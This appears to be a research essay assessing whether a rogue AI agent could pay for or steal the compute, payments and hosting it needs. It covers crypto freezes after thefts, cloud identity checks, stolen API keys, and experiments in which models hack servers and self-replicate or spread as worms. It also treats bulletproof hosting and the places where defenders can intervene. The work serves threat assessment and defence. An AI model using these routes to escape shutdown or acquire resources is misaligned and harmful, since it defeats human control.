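Some blockchains give a small group of people emergency powers. Arbitrum, a network that processes payments on top of the Ethereum blockchain, has a security council that can override the normal rules. In April 2026, thieves took $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, and the council froze $71 million of it. ethereum.miami's *Arbitrum Freezes $71M as KelpDAO Exploit Fallout Spreads* calls the freeze "technically impressive and philosophically uncomfortable". Many people use these networks because they don't want anyone to have that power.

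The episode matters for claims about unstoppable payments, because a network's users may not realise that somebody can stop their payments until it happens. It also shows that the protection is uneven, since the council could do nothing about the other $220 million or so outside its network.

### The Binance theft

The most demanding test of these controls so far came on October 29, 2026, when hackers carried out the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) describes an attacker moving coins out of Binance's wallets on ten blockchains. Most of the money left within about 20 minutes. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reports that TRM Labs and Chainalysis both attribute the theft to a North Korean hacking unit. Matthews' *World’s biggest crypto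 exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (2026) reports Binance's initial finding that the hackers may have got in through a software engineer's laptop.

According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the stablecoin issuer Tether froze $971 million of the stolen money 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle, another issuer, froze $823 million three minutes later. Together they stopped 28% of the stolen money within 40 minutes. Tether's freeze equaled more than a fifth of everything it had frozen up to April.

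Estimates of the final amount frozen are fairly close. TRM Labs put it at $2.7 billion, or 42% of what the hackers took, and Binance told reporters it was roughly $3 billion, or 48%. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) gives Elliptic's estimate of 44%, which includes coins that Arbitrum's council moved without the attackers' key.

Most of the money frozen after the Binance theft was frozen in roughly the first hour, and coins that escaped then mostly stayed out of reach. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said in an interview covered by EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) that about $2.4 billion was blocked in that time. More than three weeks later, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) put the total at $2.85 billion, barely higher than Elliptic's estimate of November 5.

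Freezing money also doesn't guarantee its recovery. The day after the theft, Binance told CBS News that it had begun recovering assets for its users (*How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, 2026). Radar Digital reported that by November 22, Binance had still not confirmed how much it had received.

Conditions for freezing the stolen money were about as good as defenders could hope for. The theft was enormous and became public almost at once, and the victim, the issuers and the tracing firms worked together. They still froze less than half of the money. Binance did better in 2022, when a hacker created about $570 million of Binance's own coin and got away with around $115 million, or 20%. But that theft involved a single coin with close links to the company, while the 2026 thieves took many kinds, including about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that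 could freeze them.

But the thieves don't seem to have spent much of that $2.4 billion. On November 22, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, where every tracing firm could see it. Elliptic had found $149 million in bitcoin passing through transactions that obscure where coins came from. Subtracting the frozen coins and those in known wallets from the original $6.36 billion leaves about $1.2 billion, part of which may reflect changes in the coins' prices.

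A government like North Korea's can leave stolen coins unspent for years. An agent with weekly bills could not wait nearly as long, so being unable to spend coins it held would be a bigger problem for it. This is an inference from one very unusual theft, though. A small agent would probably steal a few hundred or a few thousand dollars at a time, and the published figures don't show how often anyone freezes the proceeds of thefts that size.

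### Deciding and executing

Intelligence and independence are separate properties of an AI agent, though news stories about agents with cryptocurrency wallets often treat them as if they came together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic research group, that helps separate the two. It begins with a simple picture of an automated decision. A person wants something, such as a car that stops at stop signs. A program takes in information, here from the car's cameras, and decides whether to stop or keep going.

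AI models can improve the program's decisions. Trusted computers, as the term is used here, address the separate problem of whether the program runs as written. Some also keep data secret or make the program very hard to shut down. A blockchain is a trusted computer because many computers have to agree on each result and no single operator is in charge. Bitcoin has had no major outage for more than a decade, although some other blockchains have failed repeatedly.

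A wallet by itself doesn't improve the agent's judgement or keep its server running. If the server went down, nobody could spend the agent's coins unless another copy of the agent had the key.

An agent would be much harder to stop if its program ran on a system without an operator. Smart contracts already run this way, but they are small programs. Many computers repeat every step of a smart contract, which would be far too expensive for a large language model. Marino and Juels report that developers have begun to offer decentralised networks of hardware designed to prevent tampering, on which agents can run instead.

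Allen and colleagues conclude that AI and cryptocurrency are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration. Companies have mostly tried to show that decentralised AI is possible, without rigorously comparing its cost with that of ordinary data centres. Allen and colleagues also repeat an old complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", and the actions of Arbitrum's council suggest that this can be true even of large ones. For an agent trying to break even, the missing cost comparison is the bigger problem, because the agent may not be able to afford a computer that nobody can switch off.

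The same survey warns that combining agents with decentralised systems could create "unstoppable autonomous agents or rogue smart contracts". It doesn't estimate how likely this is, but calls for urgent research into which of these threats are realistic and what would work against them. The warning deserves as much attention as the doubts, because the doubts are mostly about cost and adoption, which could both change quickly. A wallet needs no registration or proof of identity, which removes one obstacle that has stopped agents elsewhere.

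Marino and Juels give an example of unintended harm. Somebody tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Normally nobody, including the creator, can alter a contract once it is on the blockchain. Shutting down the agent would therefore leave the scheme running and able to take money from new victims. However, the scheme's income couldn't revive an agent that no longer had a computer to run on.

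They go further and argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, since acquiring it is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources. The Binance theft is a good reason not to put it so strongly. The thieves acquired more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency, but within an hour more than a third of it was useless to them. The danger is still not small, because they kept control of billions more.

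Ari Juels co-edited the survey and co-wrote the earlier paper, so the two warnings are not independent. Marino and Juels call for more research on defences, including tests of agents' blockchain skills before release, fraud detection that can recognise agents, and kill switches in the contracts that agents create. The companies that make agents' tools would have to build in the kill switches, since a rogue agent would have no reason to add one.

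### Paying the supplier

The last party who can block a payment is the supplier, who can refuse to accept it. Allen and colleagues write that cryptocurrency is still not widely used for payments, so even an agent with plenty of it might find that many suppliers won't take it. The agent would then have to convert its coins to ordinary money, which means going through exchanges and their identity checks.

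Paying suppliers may become easier for an agent. Marino and Juels describe new payment standards that let websites charge agents directly in stablecoins, and the IC3 survey describes such payments as promising because the fees are low and the account does not need a human owner. Companies are building these systems for lawful agents, but the systems would also let a rogue agent pay more suppliers. The agent would still depend on stablecoin issuers, however, because they can freeze its coins.

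A supplier can also refuse a customer whose payment is valid. For example, a cloud company can check the identity of anyone renting its servers, regardless of how they pay.

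## Computing power: rented, stolen or hijacked

The computing power an agent needs depends mostly on the size of its model. An agent that buys inference from a company like MiniMax needs little more than an account and a small server. An agent that runs its own copy of a model needs a machine with enough memory to hold it.

### What it takes to run a model

To produce text at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all of a model's parameters in fast memory. They take up roughly

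$$M = N \times b$$

bytes, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bytes that store each one. Developers commonly release models at two bytes per parameter. Compressing them to one byte or half a byte saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At two bytes each, 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes (GB), more than most home computers have. The machine also needs working memory for whatever the model is reading, and agents read a lot.

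Data centres use specialised graphics processors (GPUs) for this, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, which commonly have 80 GB of memory each. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran several open-weight models on such chips. The first two rows of the table use the hardware and rental prices from that work, as reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The last row applies the H100 price to a model with 5 trillion parameters stored at one byte each. Some frontier models may be larger, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

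| Model | Chips | Rent per hour | Rent per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion parameters) | One A100 | $1–2 | $168–336 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122 billion) | Two H100s | $5–8 | $840–1,344 |
| Hypothetical frontier model (5 trillion) | 63 H100s | $158–252 | $26,500–42,300 |

The last row is a minimum, because 63 chips would hold the parameters with almost no room for anything else.

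MiniMax can charge a dollar an hour because the same chips serve many customers at once. An agent that rents a whole machine pays for every hour, including the hours it spends waiting for a reply.

A model's speed depends on how many parameters it uses for each token, and many recent models use only some of them at a time. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion, so it writes faster than its size suggests, but the machine still has to hold all 122 billion. A slow model might be fine for answering email, but it would be a handicap when searching for flawed smart contracts, where other hackers found the same two flaws within days.

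An agent that ran on a small open-weight model would be harder to switch off than one that needed a frontier model, but it would probably be worse at earning money. That disadvantage is shrinking as small models improve.

### Renting, and who checks the customer

Current models can probably handle the mechanics of renting. The obstacle in AISI's simulations was the identity check.

Real cloud companies vary in what they require from customers. The large ones typically ask for a phone number and a payment card, and limit how many powerful chips a new customer can rent. They have a commercial reason to do this, since they often bill after use and lose money when a card turns out to be stolen. But checking that a customer can pay doesn't necessarily establish who the customer is.

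In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would have had to record names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and ensure that companies reselling their services did the same. A company with a good programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that might help with hacking.

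The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021, in response to foreign hackers' use of American servers. Joe Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. That removed the legal basis for the reporting of AI training, but the identity checks still had one in Trump's 2021 order, which he left in force.

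Trade groups for internet companies objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, and warned that foreign customers would move to suppliers elsewhere. A rule about foreigners is also hard to apply, because a company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. Someone with a bought or borrowed identity may still pass the check.

India's experience supports the warning about suppliers moving. In 2022, its national cybersecurity agency ordered cloud and virtual private network (VPN) companies to keep customers' validated names, addresses and phone numbers for five years. Several VPN companies removed their servers from the country instead. VPN companies sell privacy, so they had more reason to leave than ordinary cloud companies did.

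Other proposals are aimed at AI developers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested checks on customers who rent enough computing power to build the most advanced models. Limiting the checks to very large customers answers much of the objection about cost, but the scheme would do little about an agent on a single chip, which Egan and Heim were not trying to address.

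It is unclear how much identity checks would limit a rogue agent in practice. AISI's tests are over a year old, and no published study seems to have measured how often real cloud companies turn away automated customers. Even after an agent has signed up, the provider can switch off its machine over an unpaid bill or a complaint, and the agent loses whatever was on it.

### Six hundred thousand dollars on a stolen key

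Companies that sell access to AI models give each customer an API key, a long password that a program sends with every request so that the seller knows whom to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the models at the customer's expense.

In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key gave access only to models that were already public, and METR believes the thieves reached no sensitive information. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (The Hacker News, 2026) and *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) both value the credit at about $600,000, and Woollacott adds that nobody noticed for weeks.

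At MiniMax's advertised rate of $168 a week, $600,000 would run an agent on M2.5 for about 69 years, or about 20 to 25 years at the $470 to $590 a week that a heavier workload might cost. The thieves may have used much more expensive models, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

An agent could not count on weeks of access, though. Woollacott reports that METR was not paying for the tokens, which helps explain why the theft went unnoticed for so long. A customer billed for even a small part of that sum would probably ask questions. METR's case also became news because the loss was so large, so we can learn little from it about the typical stolen key.

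The security company Sysdig, which named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in 2024, estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. At that rate, thieves would use up $600,000 in 13 days. Sysdig's figure is the most an attacker could spend under a cloud company's usage limits, not an average of victims' actual losses. Neither source gives a distribution of how long stolen keys keep working, which is needed to estimate an agent's chances of sustaining itself this way.

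The supplier can also cancel the key, which would stop every copy of the agent that relies on it.

Other people also want the keys. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it accused of selling access to its AI services through keys stolen from customers, and a court let the company seize a website the group relied on. If stolen access has a resale price, an agent would have to outbid human buyers for it or steal keys more effectively than its competitors. METR described its own attackers as external actors, distinguishing them from AI agents hacking during its evaluations.

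### What hijacked machines earned from mining

Before language models, the obvious use for someone else's processor was mining cryptocurrency. Mining income gives a rough idea of what stolen computing is worth, because mining needs no customers and the payments are often public. The agent in the Alibaba-affiliated experiment also tried mining, but nobody reported what it would have earned.

In *Botcoin* (2014), Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues made the first broad study of malware that mines bitcoin. They matched the malware to the addresses that received the proceeds and used the public ledger to reconstruct the payments. They also distinguished the cost of building a botnet from the much smaller cost of adding mining to an existing one. Mining could be worthwhile for someone who had already built a botnet for another purpose, even if it earned too little to justify building one.

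This was partly due to timing. Bitcoin's value was rising quickly, but so was the use of chips designed only for mining, which soon left ordinary computers with a negligible share of the rewards. Criminals moved to Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can still mine.

*A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) examined about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, including 1.2 million miners. The study grouped the samples into campaigns and collected the payment records published by mining pools, in which many miners combine their efforts and share the rewards. It linked more than 4.4% of all Monero to illicit mining and found that some campaigns had earned millions of dollars.

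There were about 17 million Monero coins in 2019, so 4.4% comes to roughly 750,000 coins, worth tens of millions of dollars at that year's prices. That is not much per machine, because it was earned over several years by a large number of infected computers. The total is a minimum, since some pools publish no records and the researchers can't have collected every sample.

Mining campaigns needed maintenance as well. Monero's developers changed the mining algorithm from time to time, and many campaigns stopped after a change because their operators had not updated the software on the infected machines. An AI agent might be better at this maintenance, but a processor that is mining can't run the agent's model at full speed.

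### Fifteen television boxes

In October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which concludes that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

To test whether such hardware could run a model, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, far too little to hold the whole model. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second in *Claude团队又搞事*. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, on a single local network.

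At that speed, the boxes would need about 17 minutes to write a 300-word email. They would be far too slow for much of what agents now do. M2.5 averaged 3.52 million tokens per task on a standard programming test. At a steady 0.39 tokens a second, one task would take more than 100 days. The real time could be much shorter, because most of those tokens are text that the model reads, and it reads faster than it writes, but programming would still be very slow.

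The arrangement is also fragile. A group of 15 boxes with no spares works only when every box does. If each were on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available only 46% of the time ($0.95^{15}$). At 99%, they would all be available 86% of the time. Unplugging one box would stop its group unless another box could take over, although 华尔街见闻 writes that it would barely disturb the network, which is true of a very large one. Keeping spares would reduce the number of copies the same devices could run.

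The article also considers a botnet the size of a real one that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. Divided into groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 copies. Together, these would supposedly produce 80,000 tokens a second, the same output as 40 H100s.

These figures aren't quite consistent. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 groups would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. Reaching 80,000 would take 0.6 from each group. A group might produce more if it handled several requests at once, but the article doesn't give this explanation. If 80,000 tokens a second is equivalent to 40 H100s, 52,000 would be equivalent to 26.

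Either number is very low for two million devices. Renting 40 H100s at $2.50 to $4 an hour each would cost $100 to $160 an hour, so each hijacked device would supply computing worth about 4 to 6 cents a month, or 2 to 4 cents on the lower estimate. A group of 15 devices running one copy of the model would save an agent no more than about 90 cents a month in rent. Anyone who controlled two million devices could probably find a more profitable use for them.

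Zhou and Freeman point out that a dispersed network of these boxes would have no central point where somebody could shut it off. They also note that a model could work out how to install itself on unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware can't do. When they tested installation, a model with 9 billion parameters got another small model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

It did not always succeed on the first attempt. Nolan reports that when later attempts had notes from failed ones, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later generations. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers also let the small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice, but this didn't help because the small model couldn't identify what to ask.

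In the most ambitious test, the researchers put an agent on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and told it to copy itself to the others and set up a working model on each. Running on GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the agent reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do the individual steps but not complete the whole sequence.

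However, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine. GLM-5.2 is too large to run on a television box, so a worm (malware that copies itself from one computer to another) directed by it would have to get its instructions from a data centre. The models small enough to run on these devices haven't passed the test. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026.

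Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, who objected that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and had still failed to demonstrate what the headline claimed.

Kurtzer is right that nobody has yet shown a small model spreading by itself across real household devices. The missing passwords seem a less serious flaw, because other experiments have tested whether models can break into machines and this one mainly tested what happens afterwards. Anthropic was testing whether a model could spread, so telling the agents to do so matters less than it would in a test of whether a model would try.

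Zhou and Freeman themselves expect such a worm to be slow, with a doubling time of days. The persistence condition gives an idea of how quickly defenders would have to react. With constant rates, a population that doubles every $T$ days when nobody interferes grows only if the average copy lasts longer than

$$\frac{T}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,T$$

If the number of copies doubled every three days when none were removed, copies would have to last more than about 4.3 days on average for the population to grow. Removing them faster than that would shrink the population, even if nobody ever found every copy.

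华尔街见闻 describes the researchers' suggested defences as ways to get the reproduction number below one, as with an epidemic. A television box that suddenly starts sending and receiving several gigabytes should stand out to an internet provider. Better security on new devices would leave fewer places where a copy could run, and Britain already bans weak default passwords. But older boxes will remain in use for years, so such rules work slowly.

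### From one server to the next

Palisade's experiment used machines that can run a much more capable model. The team told an agent to break into a server with a deliberate security flaw, install a copy of an open-weight model and the software that turns it into an agent, and get the copy running. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model directing the attack | Successes | Success rate |
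|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% |

The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. This makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused in 4 of 40 runs, but GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. Counting refusals as failures would lower the success rate to 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Air and colleagues consider refusals a fragile defence because they were inconsistent and anyone can retrain an open-weight model not to refuse.

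The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, since their weights stay with their developers, and installed one of the Qwen models instead. A rogue agent in the same position would have a less capable successor unless it could steal its own weights.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its runs, and less than a year later Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, singled out this trend as "genuinely new". Opus 4 broke into the server every time but usually failed to move the model across and start it, and most of the improvement came in those later steps. Anthropic and OpenAI have released considerably stronger models since these tests, so the rates are probably out of date.

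The researchers also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. They started Qwen3.6-27B on one of four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave it a single prompt. It broke into the second machine and set up a copy of itself, which did the same on the third, and that copy did the same on the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the team then stopped the experiment. Renting the four machines for that long would have cost roughly $15 to $27.

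The targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have, and login details were stored where an intruder could find them. The prompt also gave the agent the name of its target. Air and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and suspect that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. Few servers on the internet have such GPUs.

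This scarcity matters because a line of copies survives only if each copy produces more than one successor on average. That takes more than three suitable targets per copy at a 33% success rate, and more than five at 19%. Later copies may need even more. When the team restarted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from copies that earlier runs had made, it succeeded 9% of the time against the second kind of target and 6% against the third, which would require about 11 and 17 targets per copy, respectively.

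Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to Air and colleagues. That difference favours the agent, but the median covers intrusions of all kinds, many of them by people who were trying to stay hidden. Constant unauthorised use of an expensive GPU may attract attention sooner, as it did when a firewall flagged the unauthorised mining on Alibaba-affiliated servers.

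### Is stolen computing free?

A team led from the University of Toronto tested an AI worm on a simulated company network. Their paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), states that because the worm runs on stolen computing power, "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero". If that were true for a rogue agent, the break-even condition would hardly matter.

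The network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and simulated household devices, and the researchers gave each at least one security flaw. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100. Machines without a GPU could not run it, so copies of the worm on those machines sent their queries to a machine that could. The team did not publish some details of the worm because they could help criminals.

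The experiment ran 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8%). The paper also says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure appears to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm correctly identified. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

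Some of the results are worrying for defenders. The worm copied itself for up to seven generations. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that had become public after its model's training ended. A conventional worm can exploit only the flaws it was programmed to use, so companies can stop it by fixing those.

The main experiment did not run on stolen computing power, however. The team had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several simulated networks at once, so all copies of the worm used the laboratory's shared supply. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs, and taking one over added no real capacity. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster than one starting with a single suitable machine would. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up its own working model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Each part of the claim therefore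 has some evidence, but the seven-day runs don't show a worm supporting itself.

The claim that the next infection costs nothing is correct in the sense that the person who released the worm would pay no additional rent. This was already nearly true of older worms, as the paper notes. But most new infections would use the worm's computing power without adding to it. With GPUs in five of 33 machines, each GPU would have to run the model for six or seven machines on average. One GPU can serve several copies of the worm at once, so the copies wouldn't be six or seven times slower, but they would eventually have to wait for each other.

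Failed attacks also use computing power. Only 44% of attempts ended with administrator control, so the worm made more than two attempts for every success. In the formula from Qu and colleagues, these failures would normally appear as a retry cost in dollars. A worm on stolen machines loses time instead, and it may not have much time if somebody is already cleaning up the network. Each new infection also gives the network's owner another chance to notice the worm.

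An agent that uses stolen GPUs to run itself gives up whatever it could have earned by mining with them or renting them out. If GPU machines made up the same share of the worm's machines as of the whole network, the worm would have about three at the end of an average run. Renting three A100s would cost $504 to $1,008 a week, although the agent might get much less than the full market price for stolen ones.

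For a rogue agent, hijacking affects the first inequality most. If the agent needs no rented server and no paid inference, most of the terms on the cost side disappear, and a very small income, or possibly none, would be enough. Its survival would then depend on the persistence condition, and the pharmacy ledgers and freelance scores would have little bearing on it.

An agent's weak earning power therefore protects defenders least against hijacking, but hijacking has its own difficulties. Machines that can run a capable model are scarce, expensive and likely to have an owner who looks after them. Television boxes are plentiful and often neglected, but 15 of them together produce only one token every two and a half seconds. The small models that would fit on these boxes are improving quickly, so the boxes' limits may ease faster than the difficulty of hijacking more powerful machines.

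An agent still trying to earn money would also need customers or victims to be able to find it. A hijacked machine is a poor place to host an online shop because somebody could clean or unplug it at any time.

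## Hosting companies that tolerate crime

A phishing page or an online shop earns money only while people can reach it, so criminals often rent a server for it. Ordinary hosting companies are cheap but tend to close an account once victims, banks or security researchers complain, so some criminals pay more for a "bulletproof" host, which tolerates crime.

These hosts mainly sell virtual servers, which are shares of a larger machine, and dedicated servers, which are whole machines. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) lists criminal uses including phishing pages, forums, sites where ransomware gangs negotiate with victims, and control servers that send instructions to malware. Most of these need little computing power. CORRECTIV's *Hacks and Propaganda*, an investigation of a host sanctioned by the European Union, reports that the host's cheapest server costs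 5.99 euros a month.

Criminals pay extra for hosts that tolerate crime because interruptions cost them money. If a phishing page goes down an hour after the emails go out, most people who click will find nothing there. A botnet can't receive new commands while its control server is offline.

### McColo and the return of spam

In the 2000s, a bulletproof host was typically a single company with its own network. One of the best known was McColo, in California. On November 11, 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing evidence of what it hosted. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) records that this took the controllers of six major botnets offline. The botnets controlled from McColo had been sending more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009).

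Reported drops in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, a nonprofit that publishes blocklists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. It thinks the lowest figures probably came from email providers that counted only the spam that got past blocklists. Traffic at one British internet provider fits this explanation, because spam from blocklisted addresses fell by a larger proportion than total spam. People would therefore have seen spam in their inboxes fall by less than 60%.

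McColo regained a connection through another company, Telia, which cancelled it within hours. In that time, the hijacked computers began sending spam again. They had stayed infected after losing contact with their control servers, so the botnets' operators mainly needed somewhere else to host those servers.

Spam started to rise after two weeks and was back at its old level in the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown. If it fell by 60%, stayed at that level for two weeks and then rose steadily, disconnecting one company prevented about a third of the spam that would otherwise have been sent over those four months.

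### From rogue networks to resellers

A network full of criminal websites is fairly easy to recognise by its unusual concentration of abuse. After defenders learned to do this, many hosts stopped running their own networks and rented servers from ordinary providers, which mixed their customers in with lawful ones.

*The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025), written for Spamhaus, reports that most of the bulletproof hosts Spamhaus tracks now split their business between several companies. One may own the servers while others supply the building, the internet connection or the network addresses. When somebody complains, each company says its customer is responsible. Arnold thinks seizing a single part is unlikely to stop such an operation permanently.

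Some hosts still own all their infrastructure, mostly in places where police action is less effective, notably Russia. But a data centre is slow and expensive to move once investigators know where it is. After a raid in 2020, one Dutch host that owned its building removed most of the malware and phishing from its network. Arnold thinks it has since allowed only pirated content and similar material. This change probably did a good deal to protect victims, but it would not appear in a count of closed hosts.

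### Inside MaxiDed

The most detailed evidence on the economics of reselling comes from MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police closed in May 2018. They seized its servers and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed more than seven years of orders, prices and payments in the company's database. The records are unusually trustworthy because police had intercepted traffic to the company's main administrative server for over two years, and the intercepted data matched the database.

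MaxiDed, which had no network of its own, ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers belonging to lawful hosting companies. It took 20% of each sale. Each listing stated which kinds of abuse, if any, the merchant would allow. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name and didn't know the merchants existed.

Over the company's lifetime, 6,782 customers bought servers from it, and about two thirds of them bought at least one that openly allowed abuse. At its peak, the company managed 1,620 servers. The table gives the median monthly prices.

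| Type of server | No abuse allowed | Abuse allowed | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | $25 | $35 | 40% |
| Dedicated | $95 | $146 | 54% |

These markups are much smaller than the trade's reputation suggests, but the price depended on the kind of abuse allowed. Servers that let customers send traffic under a false address, the riskiest category, had a median price of $174, about 3.5 times the $50 for servers that allowed no abuse. Better machines may explain some of that difference, because the comparison combines virtual and dedicated servers.

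The markup was more for permission to abuse a server than for protection from shutdown. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the lawful provider shut down their server. Providers shut down between 15% and 23% of the servers that allowed abuse, depending on the category, and 16% of those that did not. This comparison slightly understates the protection MaxiDed gave, since the worst activities would presumably have ended sooner on an ordinary server. But in one exchange, MaxiDed told a customer to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to have a suspended server switched back on, about twice the median monthly rent of a dedicated server. Noroozian and colleagues suggest replacing the term "bulletproof hosting" with "agile abuse enablers".

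MaxiDed was legally based in Dominica, in the Caribbean, but its servers were elsewhere. Moldova had the most servers that allowed abuse, followed by Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands. Dominica was not among the top 20 locations. These locations are approximate because the researchers worked them out from network addresses.

### Few chokepoints and almost no profit

Noroozian and colleagues looked for a supplier whose refusal would have hurt MaxiDed and found few good candidates. The merchants had used 394 lawful hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of all the servers sold for abuse, but only five of the fifteen served both of the leading merchants, so none seems to have offered anything that others could not. Supply also far exceeded demand, as customers bought only about 20% of the listings that allowed abuse.

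The merchants were more concentrated, with two of them posting 89% of the listings that allowed abuse. Those two probably made 70% of sales. The paper also gives their share as 94%, but elsewhere it gives that figure for five merchants. Losing the two would have hurt MaxiDed badly, but outsiders had no good way to identify them. In a sample of servers from reputable hosting companies, public records named a further renter in only 24% of cases and never named MaxiDed. The merchants could also move their listings to another marketplace once MaxiDed closed.

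Payments were a weak point in MaxiDed's early years, but it later moved towards cryptocurrency. Its remaining weak point was its poor finances. The costs below cover payments to merchants and hosting companies, but not staff, offices or equipment.

| Year | Revenue | Costs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $80,000 | $1,000 | $79,000 |
| 2012 | $345,000 | $72,000 | $273,000 |
| 2013 | $458,000 | $180,000 | $278,000 |
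| 2014 | $420,000 | $329,000 | $91,000 |
| 2015 | $615,000 | $571,000 | $44,000 |
| 2016 | $733,000 | $726,000 | $7,000 |
| 2017 | $566,000 | $873,000 | –$306,000 |
| 2018 (to May) | $178,000 | $363,000 | –$185,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,395,000** | **$3,115,000** | **$281,000** |

Even the total of $281,000 may be too high. All of it came from the first three years, and costs of about $1,000 in 2011 seem implausibly low for a company that resold other people's servers. The researchers found gaps and inconsistencies in the records, mostly from 2011 and 2012, so some early payments may be missing.

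MaxiDed's hosting business lost $349,000 from 2014 onwards, partly because its owners also ran a file-sharing site that never paid for its servers. The site, which hosted child abuse material among other things, owed MaxiDed $399,000. If all of that debt dated from 2014 or later, paying it would have turned the loss into a profit of about $50,000, before salaries.

Noroozian and colleagues infer that even a small increase in costs might make such a business unsustainable. This is plausible, but MaxiDed stayed open through 2017 despite a large loss, probably because the file-sharing site made its owners $4.4 million between 2013 and 2018. If an increase affected all hosts, they could also pass it on to their customers. Adding 10% to the median price of a dedicated server would cost the customer about $15 a month, which a successful criminal could easily afford.

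The study covers only one host, MaxiDed, whose owners may not have cared much whether it made a profit. Hosts that specialise in riskier customers, or that sell real protection, could have higher profit margins. Still, MaxiDed shows that a host can be large and well known in its trade without earning much.

### Sanctions and seizures since 2025

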